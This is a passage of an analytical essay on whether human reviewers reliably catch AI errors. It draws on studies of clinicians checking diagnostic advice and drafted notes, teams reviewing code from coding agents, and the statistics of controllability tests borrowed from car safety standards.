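The AI in this experiment was simulated. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI's 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that radiologists can follow bad advice, but a hospital can't use 20% or 46% as its own catch rate.

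According to Sánchez, Taib and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examine 60 mammograms both with and without AI. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed readers looking less at cancers the AI had missed, which may explain the drop. A developer who tested these readers without the AI would have greatly overestimated how many of its misses they would catch. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

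Clinicians may do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. These losses are much smaller than the loss Taib and colleagues found, but the tasks also differed.

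In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs of wounds whether moisture had damaged the skin, first alone and then with advice from image-recognition software. The odds of a correct answer were ten times as high after correct advice as after wrong advice. At those odds, someone who is right 50% of the time after wrong advice would be right about 91% of the time after correct advice. Whether the advice was correct mattered more than the person's experience, qualifications or skill without AI. People's trust in AI made no significant difference, so a hospital could not have identified the good checkers by asking how much they trusted AI.

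A heart tracing gives clinicians better evidence for checking a computer's reading. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, which implies they rejected it in about three quarters. Even so, 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

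These studies all focus on cases where the software was wrong. In routine screening, such cases can be rare enough that the overall results are still good. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

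The trial did not measure a catch rate, but a safety case for that screening program may not need one, because the results already reflect every error the radiologists caught, missed or introduced. A developer who relies on such a trial shouldn't also count the radiologists' checking as an additional safeguard.

### Diagnosing with a language model

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output, and all could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

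The physicians who received the flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed-advice group got about 62% of the other three right. Their catch rate was probably lower than 62%, because physicians who never read the bad advice had no error to catch, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

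Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The training may have helped, but these physicians still did not catch errors reliably.

Errors that a model makes by itself may be harder to catch than planted ones. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a program that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were designed to be difficult. The doctor could see the program's suggestions in 140 consultations, chosen at random, while in the other 120 the program ran with its suggestions hidden.

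When the visible copilot's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the copilot was hidden, doctors made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Doctors who couldn't see the copilot could not have copied its error, so the case itself must have led both them and the AI to the wrong diagnosis. Eliminating automation bias would not prevent these errors, which engineers would call common-cause failures.

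The copilot still helped the doctors overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 75% of consultations with the copilot and 65% without it. The benefit came from the harder cases, and doctors did slightly worse with the copilot in the easiest quarter. The doctors without the copilot could not use any reference materials. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the copilot.

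How a model presents its answer can also affect how often clinicians catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI, while others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | How often the model was right | How often radiologists accepted a right diagnosis | How often they accepted a wrong diagnosis |
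|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning correctly diagnosed 12 percentage points more cases than those without AI. A ranked list of five diagnoses made wrong answers hardest to reject, although the FDA's exemption favors software that offers options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so people stop considering other diagnoses. But the model did not make the same errors in every format, so some of the difference between formats may come from which cases it got wrong.

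Other researchers found that explanations gave little protection. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a biased answer did no better after they saw the model's reasoning. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, not a statistically significant improvement. An explanation probably helps most when it contains a flaw the clinician can recognize.

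### Checking drafted notes and messages

A drafted note should be easier to check than a diagnosis, because the clinician usually knows what happened. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six emergency physicians in Seoul to write discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and later by editing an AI draft. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false details, and the least experienced left them in.

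Five out of six is 83%, but we can infer little about other errors from this because all six physicians were looking at the same one. They had also written about the same patient earlier in the study, which may have made the invented splint easier to spot. On the other hand, they were working from records, while a doctor who had treated the patient might remember that there was no splint.

Song and colleagues also found six drafts that left something out. They checked whether the physicians' own notes contained the missing items, not whether physicians restored them when editing. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the physician's own note lacked the item too, and the researchers concluded that the items were probably not critical to safety. That may be right, but physicians and AI could also overlook the same important details, and then the physician's review would not catch the omissions.

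Three other emergency physicians rated the notes without knowing how each was written. They scored the edited drafts slightly lower than the unedited ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.45 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 against 4.34), though the differences were no longer significant when the researchers used only the first ratings of each case. Editing made the notes more concise. The handwritten notes scored lowest for correctness, completeness and clinical usefulness, but they were more concise than the unedited drafts. The physicians who edited the drafts spent a median of 32 seconds per note, and the ratings don't show that their edits made the drafts more accurate.

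The highest catch rate comes from an older technology, speech recognition. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost 90%. A language model's mistakes may be harder to catch because they tend to read well, whereas a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense.

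Omissions are harder to catch than inventions, because the doctor has to remember the consultation and realize that part of it is missing from the page.

Omissions may also do more harm in total than inventions. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes were invented, and the notes left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. About 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions were serious, meaning they could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. If a consultation ran to 150 sentences and its note to 50, the note would have 0.3 serious inventions and 0.9 serious omissions on average. Each invention is more likely to be serious, but serious omissions would be more than twice as common.

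Clinicians have the same difficulty when an alarm fails to sound. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see one alert at a time, so they cannot judge how the model performs across all patients.

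Surveys cannot measure how often clinicians catch AI errors, because people can report only the errors they noticed. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes. About 32% said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. A doctor who rarely corrects anything may have an accurate scribe or may be overlooking its mistakes. The doctors reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient had a complex history, which suggests that hospitals should first test how well doctors catch errors in those consultations.

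AI-drafted replies to patients' messages also need testing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of the AI's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. In one health system, only 2.6% of drafts were used with few or no edits. Frequent editing shows that clinicians engage with the text, but they may adjust the tone and leave in a wrong instruction.

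### When the AI is better than its checker

Several of these studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and newer models are much more capable. As the AI improves, it makes fewer errors for a clinician to catch and gives more correct answers that a clinician might override.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation the researchers offered was that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the trial did not test this. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

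In the Madrid copilot study, the copilot's main suggestion was right in 89 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it, while the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 79. The doctors' first diagnosis matched the copilot's right suggestion in 73 consultations, so they passed over a correct answer in 16 of the 89. If all 73 matches counted as correct diagnoses, the doctors were right in only six of the 51 consultations where the copilot was wrong. Passing over 16 correct answers and catching six errors would explain the difference of ten.

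Rejecting a wrong answer is also easier than finding the right one. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses, yet the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. In 1,000 such cases, the model would be right in 800, and the radiologists would keep at least 726 of those correct answers. Since their total was still below 800, they must have corrected fewer than 74 (37%) of the model's 200 errors. They must therefore have replaced nearly half of the wrong diagnoses they rejected with other wrong ones.

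Suppose a doctor corrects 30% of an AI's wrong diagnoses and overrides 8% of its right ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases as the AI improves but the doctor's rates stay the same.

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Right answers overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 56 | 266 |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 64 | 204 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 76 | 111 |
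| 1% | 10 | 3 | 79 | 86 |

Review helps only if the AI's error rate is above a break-even point:

break-even error rate = false-override rate ÷ (false-override rate + catch rate)

In this example, the doctor's review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above 0.08 ÷ 0.38, or about 21%. If the AI's error rate is 5%, her review more than doubles the number of errors. In practice she might override a better AI less often, but she might then also catch fewer of its mistakes.

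These comparisons may be unfair to doctors, because a written case gives the AI and the doctor the same information. At the bedside, a doctor can notice that the patient is struggling to breathe or has misunderstood a question. An unnecessary scan also does far less harm than a missed cancer, so a reviewer whose overrides introduce more mistakes than they correct can still make patients safer.

Hospitals can also reduce false overrides by having doctors keep the AI's diagnosis on their list when they disagree with it. In the Madrid study, the doctor's first diagnosis was correct in 79 consultations, and at least one of the doctor's diagnoses was correct in 105. A doctor who lists the AI's diagnosis beside her own can order a test to decide between them. The test takes time and money, but she does not have to choose while she is unsure.

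### Which clinical reviews could earn credit

If regulators applied the car standard's 90% threshold to catch rates, none of the clinician reviews in these studies would justify less rigorous safety assurance. Some clinical uses are still promising enough to test properly.

The case for relying on clinicians to catch errors is strongest when a clinician checks a draft note about a patient she has just seen, because she remembers the visit and can correct the text before anyone acts on it. If tests under a normal workload showed that clinicians catch a high share of errors in what these notes state, the developer could count their review as a safeguard against those errors. The developer would still need to control omissions as if nobody read the note, unless a separate test showed that clinicians add what is missing.

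Software that marks a spot on an image could be held to a less strict standard for false alarms, because the clinician can look at the spot and dismiss it. When the software misses something, nothing prompts her to look, and the mammogram study by Taib and colleagues suggests that the absence of a mark may make her less likely to. Relaxing any standard on these grounds would also depend on clinicians keeping their skills, which some endoscopists may have lost after working with AI.

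The case for counting on doctors to catch the AI's errors is weakest for diagnostic advice, especially when the AI is more accurate than the doctor. The developer should show that the AI is safe enough alone, or measure patient outcomes when doctors and the AI work together, as the MASAI trial did. For a dangerous diagnosis, a biopsy or blood test may be a better safeguard than a doctor's opinion of the AI's answer, because it provides new evidence.

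## Code review when AI writes faster than people read

The number of patients a clinic sees each day limits how many AI-drafted notes its doctors have to check. Programmers have no similar limit, because they can ask several coding agents (AI systems that write and test code with little supervision) for changes at once. Their colleagues are supposed to read all the resulting code, and how many errors they catch depends on how much there is as well as how well they read it.

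To change a shared program, an author submits the change as a pull request. One or more colleagues read it, comment on particular lines and ask for revisions. Once they approve, the author merges the change into the program. A reviewer can complete all four steps of a catch, because they can notice a suspicious line, work out what is wrong with it, and block the change before any user runs the code. But each step takes time, and reviewers have less time for each change when authors write faster.

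### When 600 changes arrive and the team can read 400

Suppose a team has 100 hours a week for review and spends 15 minutes on each change, so it can read 400 changes a week. Its programmers start using agents and submit 600 a week. If the reviewers keep their old pace, the backlog grows by 200 changes a week. After ten weeks, 2,000 changes are waiting, and a new one waits five weeks for review. By then the rest of the program may have changed so much that the new code no longer fits.

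If the team insists on reading everything in the week it arrives, the time per change falls from 15 minutes to 10. If the changes also double in length, from 60 lines to 120, reviewers have 5 seconds per line instead of 15.

The table shows how this could affect safety. It assumes that one change in ten contains an error, and that reviewers catch 60% of errors in a 15-minute review and 50% in a 10-minute review. It also assumes the team can pick out 200 safer changes, only 2% of which contain an error.

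| What the team does | Changes merged per week | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 400 for 15 minutes each and lets the rest wait | 400 | 16 |
| Reads 400 for 15 minutes each and refuses the rest | 400 | 16 |
| Reads all 600 for 10 minutes each | 600 | 30 |
| Reads 400 for 15 minutes each and merges a random 200 unread | 600 | 36 |
| Reads the riskier 400 for 15 minutes each and merges the safer 200 unread | 600 | 26 |

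If a team reads all 600 changes quickly, it merges 50% more code but lets through almost twice as many errors. To get back to 16 errors, it would need a coding model that makes errors in about 5.3% of changes instead of 10%. The model's developer would have to prove this lower error rate, even though neither the model nor the reviewers' skill had changed.

### How much more code arrives

Meta's figures are close to this example. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average size of a human-authored change, measured in significant lines of code, grew by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as many lines. Reviewers get to a smaller share of changes within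 24 hours than before, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

Other companies report smaller increases. In *AI in Engineering Q2 2026 Benchmarks Research Readout* (2026), DX, which sells engineering analytics, reports that the average pull request grew from 42 lines to 72.

Much of the extra code never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools, including autonomous agents, cumulatively increased saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. This is probably because people still have to do some of the steps in between, such as reviewing code and deciding what is worth building and releasing. The gap therefore doesn't show how much of the delay comes from review.

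### Slower review or shallower review

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked at review more directly, using data from Jellyfish, an analytics platform that records coding activity, tasks and calendars. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with trends at firms that hadn't yet. The comparison is sound if both groups would have followed the same trends without the tools.

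Their November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. He reports these changes after firms adopted coding agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time spent in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
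| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

These results support the common claim that code piles up in front of reviewers. But Chen and Stratton found no sign that overwhelmed reviewers then approve changes without reading them, so that more bugs reach users, as is also often claimed. Woodruff had made this second claim two days earlier and withdrew it after reading their paper.

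These firms seem to have coped by adding review labor. It grew about as much as the number of lines, so reviewers spent roughly as much effort on each line as before. In the queue example, this would be like adding to the team's 100 hours. But a firm can't do this indefinitely by hiring, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and new employees take time to learn it.

Reviewers at one large software company gave a less reassuring account. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers there, most of them with heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and used 2,590 responses. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume and 22% found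 it easier. Oversized changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often.

The survey doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and Stratton, because a reviewer can spend more time on a change and still feel she has skimmed it if the change has doubled in length. Only about 9% of the people Newman and colleagues contacted gave usable answers, and those who were struggling may have been more eager to respond.

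Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. But those 228 developers may have used AI in ways that left no trace in the repository, in which case AI could still be part of the cause.

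Industry surveys mostly measure review delays. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since adopting AI, 38% had seen review slow down and 25% had seen it speed up. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't cope. The survey also found that 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. That result is harder to attribute to the sponsor's interest because it concerns understanding rather than capacity.

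### Errors that get past review

A slow approval may mean that the reviewer read the change carefully, or that she skimmed it after it sat in a queue. To calculate the catch rate, a company would need to know how many errors the submitted code contained and how many of them reviewers found. None of these studies measured the catch rate. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organizations tracked defects that reached production, while 30% said their organizations tracked how much AI they used.

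The number of bug reports stayed flat, which is some evidence that review works. If 35.7% more changes came in with the same error rate, and bug reports reflect the errors that got through, then the share of errors that reviewers missed must have fallen by about a quarter, for example from 40% to about 29%. But the AI-written code may have had fewer errors before review, or users may not have found the new bugs yet. Woodruff adds that the data don't include production outages, and that firms which pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

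Other researchers count reverts, which are merged changes that someone later undoes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found odds ratios for a revert that ranged from 0.50 to 1.31 against the same baseline. If people reverted 2% of the baseline changes, they would revert about 1% of the best agent's and 2.6% of the worst agent's. AI-written changes in popular repositories showed signs of security problems no more often than human-written ones. This may be because people gave the agents small, well-defined tasks.

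Entelligence (2026), a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, reports the opposite trend across 2,444 engineering organizations. Reverts grew 3.7-fold while pull requests grew 2.6-fold, so reverts per pull request rose by about 42%. Neither result measures a catch rate, because programmers sometimes revert sound code as a precaution and often fix a faulty change without reverting it.

The wide range between agents is another reason for a company to measure its reviewers' catch rate again when it switches agents.

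### Smaller changes and authors who check their own

Companies can move some of the review work back to the people who submit the code. When Newman and colleagues asked for the two most helpful measures, the most popular choice, at 27%, was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them. Almost as many (26%) chose giving reviewers more context about what the author intended, and 11% chose blocking changes above a certain size or complexity.

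The rationale is that an author who must understand and explain each change can't submit code faster than she understands it. Many authors apparently skip this step. Of the respondents, 49% said they now more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee described asking colleagues why they had done something and hearing, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

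Smaller changes are easier to follow, and a reviewer who finds a fault in one can reject it without rejecting everything else. But splitting 600 changes of 120 lines into 1,200 changes of 60 lines leaves the same 72,000 lines to read. A size limit reduces the workload only if it leads authors to submit less code.

Self-review can count toward the safety case if a company measures how many errors authors remove. But reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because authors will have already removed the ones that are easiest to find. An author who was misled by the agent's explanation of its code may also repeat it to the reviewer and mislead her too.

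### Reading in depth only where the risk is high

Meta has stopped asking people to read every change. Its system, RADAR, lets some low-risk changes merge without human review and sends the rest to people. Standard edits by a vetted script can go straight through. Most changes from AI agents must pass three checks:

- Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial reporting law.
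- A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and the score must be below a limit.
- A language model reads the code, and must find no sign of risk and be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.

Meta's main coding agent works from standard prompts, each for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A prompt qualifies for automatic merging only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. Each prompt also has a daily limit on automatic merges.

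Reviewers then have more time for dangerous changes, if the risk score can find them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes finds 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident. The 1,000 flagged changes contain six of them, and the other 9,000 contain four. If reviewers who read everything catch 30% of the ten, they stop three incidents. If they read only the flagged changes, they must catch more than half of the six to do better. They might well manage it, since they have ten times as long for each change, but they can't stop more than six.

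RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes by the time of the paper. These changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents one fiftieth as often. But Meta had picked them because they looked safe, so the lower rates may not be due to automated review. If the risk score works, these changes would have caused few incidents even without review. Meta could separate the effect of review from the effect of selection by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers anyway and counting the errors they found. Adams and colleagues leave the study of escaped defects to future work.

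A smaller company can sort changes by simpler rules. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rights or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area, no matter who or what wrote them. Most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review are no longer allowed to skip it until their record improves. In the LeadDev survey, though, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

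Under this approach, a company can count human review as a safeguard only for the code changes that people read. For the rest, it needs evidence that the model makes few serious errors on that type of task, or that automated checks catch them. It also needs evidence that the risk score is accurate, because nobody will review a faulty change that is scored as safe.

### Undoing a change after it is merged

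A company can also limit the harm from errors that reviewers miss. Meta releases changes in stages, monitors its systems and quickly restores the earlier version if something goes wrong. This corresponds to controllability in ISO 26262, the car safety standard, although it comes after the review instead of during it.

A rollback, which restores the earlier version, has an advantage over review because engineers can do it before they understand the error. Understanding the error is the second step of a catch and often the slowest. If payments start failing an hour after a release, engineers can undo the release and look for the cause later.

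Teams can't rely on staged releases alone. A staged release could have contained CrowdStrike's faulty update, but staging works only if errors show up early. If half of all errors stay hidden until everyone has the new version, staging prevents only about half of the harm on average. Entelligence puts the average time to catch a bug in production at 11.6 days, longer than a company might want to wait between stages. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but would have broken mail viewing for nearly everyone. The team noticed only after merging it.

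Rolling back a change restores the program, but it doesn't bring back deleted records or make leaked passwords secret again. Rolling back is harder when the change is large, as DX warns, or when programmers have built other changes on top of it.

The company can therefore justify less rigor when a coding model adjusts the layout of a web page than when the same model edits the code that deletes customer accounts. To justify the lower rigor, it should plant harmless faults in real releases and measure how long staff take to notice and reverse them. That time has to be shorter than the time in which a real fault could do permanent damage.

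### Refusing what nobody can read

The simplest way to protect the catch rate is to accept no more changes for review than reviewers can read. In the queue example, the team would take 400 changes a week and ask authors to choose which 200 to drop or postpone. Reviewers would keep their 15 minutes per change, so a catch rate measured under that workload would still be a reasonable guide, and the team would need no more evidence about the coding model than before.

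A team ships less software than it could if review doesn't speed up along with coding. Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years and, in Woodruff's account, found that output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continued at its current pace, but by 341.4% if review sped up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that executives who see these figures will press for faster approvals. A company could speed up review with better tests and smaller changes, or by approving more code unread. Time to approval would fall in both cases, so managers who track only that number couldn't tell which had happened.

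A limit on submissions makes the most sense where errors are dangerous and hard to undo. For a prototype that nobody depends on, refusing a third of the changes to keep out 14 errors (30 minus 16 in the example) would probably not be worthwhile.

### Should people still read every change?

Most companies still have people review AI-generated code. In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually reviewed most or all of it before merging. A LeadDev article reports that 57% of organizations require people to review all of it. Newman and colleagues describe how far policies have diverged. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security organization, and Debian, which makes a free operating system, require human review of every change, while StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that people must not review the code.

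One argument for no longer requiring people to read all code is that they can't read three times as much in the same hours. A rule that says they must will lead them to approve code without reading it, and it wastes their attention on routine edits. There is also some evidence that reading would not have helped where automation failed. When experts at Meta examined the production incidents in their study, none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that a reviewer would have missed them too. But these were rare failures among changes that Meta had already judged to be low-risk, so they are weak evidence about riskier ones, and Chen and Stratton's results suggest that reviewers still send back a lot of faulty code.

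Others defend human review by arguing that finding bugs was never its main purpose. Programmers also use it to teach each other, agree on designs and keep track of how the program works. One interviewee hesitated to hand review to an agent because he said it was his main way of understanding what was happening in the product. AI seems to be reducing some of these benefits. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of developers agreed that review now felt less like a chance to mentor, and 19% disagreed. They were split on whether it had become less useful for understanding the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed). Most (71%) said their reviews had shifted toward questions of design and intent.

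If that is what review is for, companies should keep it but be careful about counting it as a safeguard. A reviewer who asks whether a feature is a good idea may not notice that it fails on February 29. The company then needs almost as much other evidence about coding errors as it would without her approval. Her approval could still reduce the evidence needed about errors of intent, such as an agent solving the wrong problem, if tests show that reviewers catch them. Review also helps indirectly, because an engineer who knows the code can repair it faster when it fails.

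A company that stops having people read code changes can't claim any safety credit for human review. In the queue example, a team that merged all 600 changes unread would need a model that makes errors in no more than about 2.7% of them to let only 16 faulty changes through, compared with 10% when people read 400 changes properly. Automated tests or an AI reviewer could make up part of the difference, but only if the company can show that they catch the errors this particular model makes.

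## How a catch rate can be measured

A company that wants credit for human review has to find out what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch. Carmakers test a similar claim, that drivers can control a failure, by recruiting ordinary drivers, causing the failure and counting how many avoid harm. The same statistics work for doctors who check notes and engineers who review code.

### Twenty drivers without a failure

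The usual guide to these tests is a code of practice for driver assistance systems from RESPONSE 3, a European industry project. Under that code, if 20 out of 20 drivers control a failure, the carmaker may conclude that at least 85% of all drivers could. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) is a successor for more automated cars but leaves driver assistance to the older code.

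*How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces*, by three BMW researchers (Forster, Naujoks and Keinath, 2021), explains where this rule comes from. Suppose exactly 85% of drivers could control the failure. The chance that two randomly chosen drivers both succeed is 0.85 × 0.85, and the chance that n drivers all succeed is 0.85 to the power n, which is about 4.6% for 19 drivers. If the true rate were 85% or lower, all 19 drivers would succeed less than one time in 20. Statisticians describe such a result as showing a rate above 85% with 95% confidence.

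To find the number of drivers for any required rate, set the chance of a lucky pass equal to 1 − confidence and solve for n:

n = log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(required rate)

| Rate to show, at 95% confidence | Drivers needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Twenty drivers are one more than the minimum needed to show that 85% of drivers can control the failure. But the car standard's class C2 requires 90%, which takes 29 drivers. The code accepts 20 anyway, although a perfect result from 20 drivers can't rule out that 14% of all drivers would fail, and the class allows only 10%. One defense is that a perfect score is hard to get. If 90% of drivers could control the failure, all 20 would succeed only 12% of the time, and a carmaker would need a true rate of about 97% to have an even chance of passing.

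For class C1, which requires 99%, the code considers a statistical proof too much effort, and carmakers usually rely on expert judgment. The code allows expert review, but Galaske, Farid and Bengler point out in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* that it gives no quantifiable requirements for such a review. Carmakers therefore often claim the largest reduction in rigor without testing drivers.

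### Allowing a few misses

A test that no driver may fail also rejects many good systems. If 99% of drivers can control a system failure, the chance that all 29 drivers in a test do so is only about 75% (0.99 to the power 29). The carmaker would therefore fail about one time in four, even though the test is only meant to show that at least 90% of drivers can control the failure.

A tester can allow some failures and still show the same rate by testing more drivers. Forster and colleagues calculate that showing a rate of 90% requires 46 drivers if one fails and 61 if two fail. The table shows how often systems of different quality would pass each version of the test.

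| Drivers | Failures allowed | Passes if the true rate is 90% | Passes if it is 95% | Passes if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |

All three tests are equally strict with a system that barely reaches 90%, but a good system is more likely to pass the larger ones. It can pass them even if a participant fails for an unrelated reason, such as misunderstanding an instruction.

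The tester has to choose the sample size in advance. Forster and colleagues warn against adding participants after a disappointing result. Suppose a tester plans for 29 drivers, sees one fail, and then recruits 17 more in the hope of passing the 46-driver test. Allowing this extension raises the chance that a system with a catch rate of exactly 90% will pass from 5% to about 7%, and each further extension would raise it again.

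A high score in a small sample can also be misleading. NHTSA's guidelines on driver distraction accept an in-car display if at least 21 of 24 drivers meet the criteria for how long they look away from the road. That is 87.5% of the sample, but it shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 71% of all drivers would meet the criteria. A safety case should use this lower bound, which is the lowest rate still reasonably compatible with the result.

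### A surprise on the test track

Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* reports a test of this kind from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. Twenty people drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and 19 drove the same car manually. None of the 39 had practical experience with such systems, and all believed they were there to judge the car's use and comfort.

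For about 30 minutes, each driver followed another car around a track at up to 60 km/h. Then an experimenter pulled a dummy obstacle out of a tent and into the lane. The car in front swerved around it about a second before impact. Autopilot could not avoid the obstacle, so the driver had to brake or steer.

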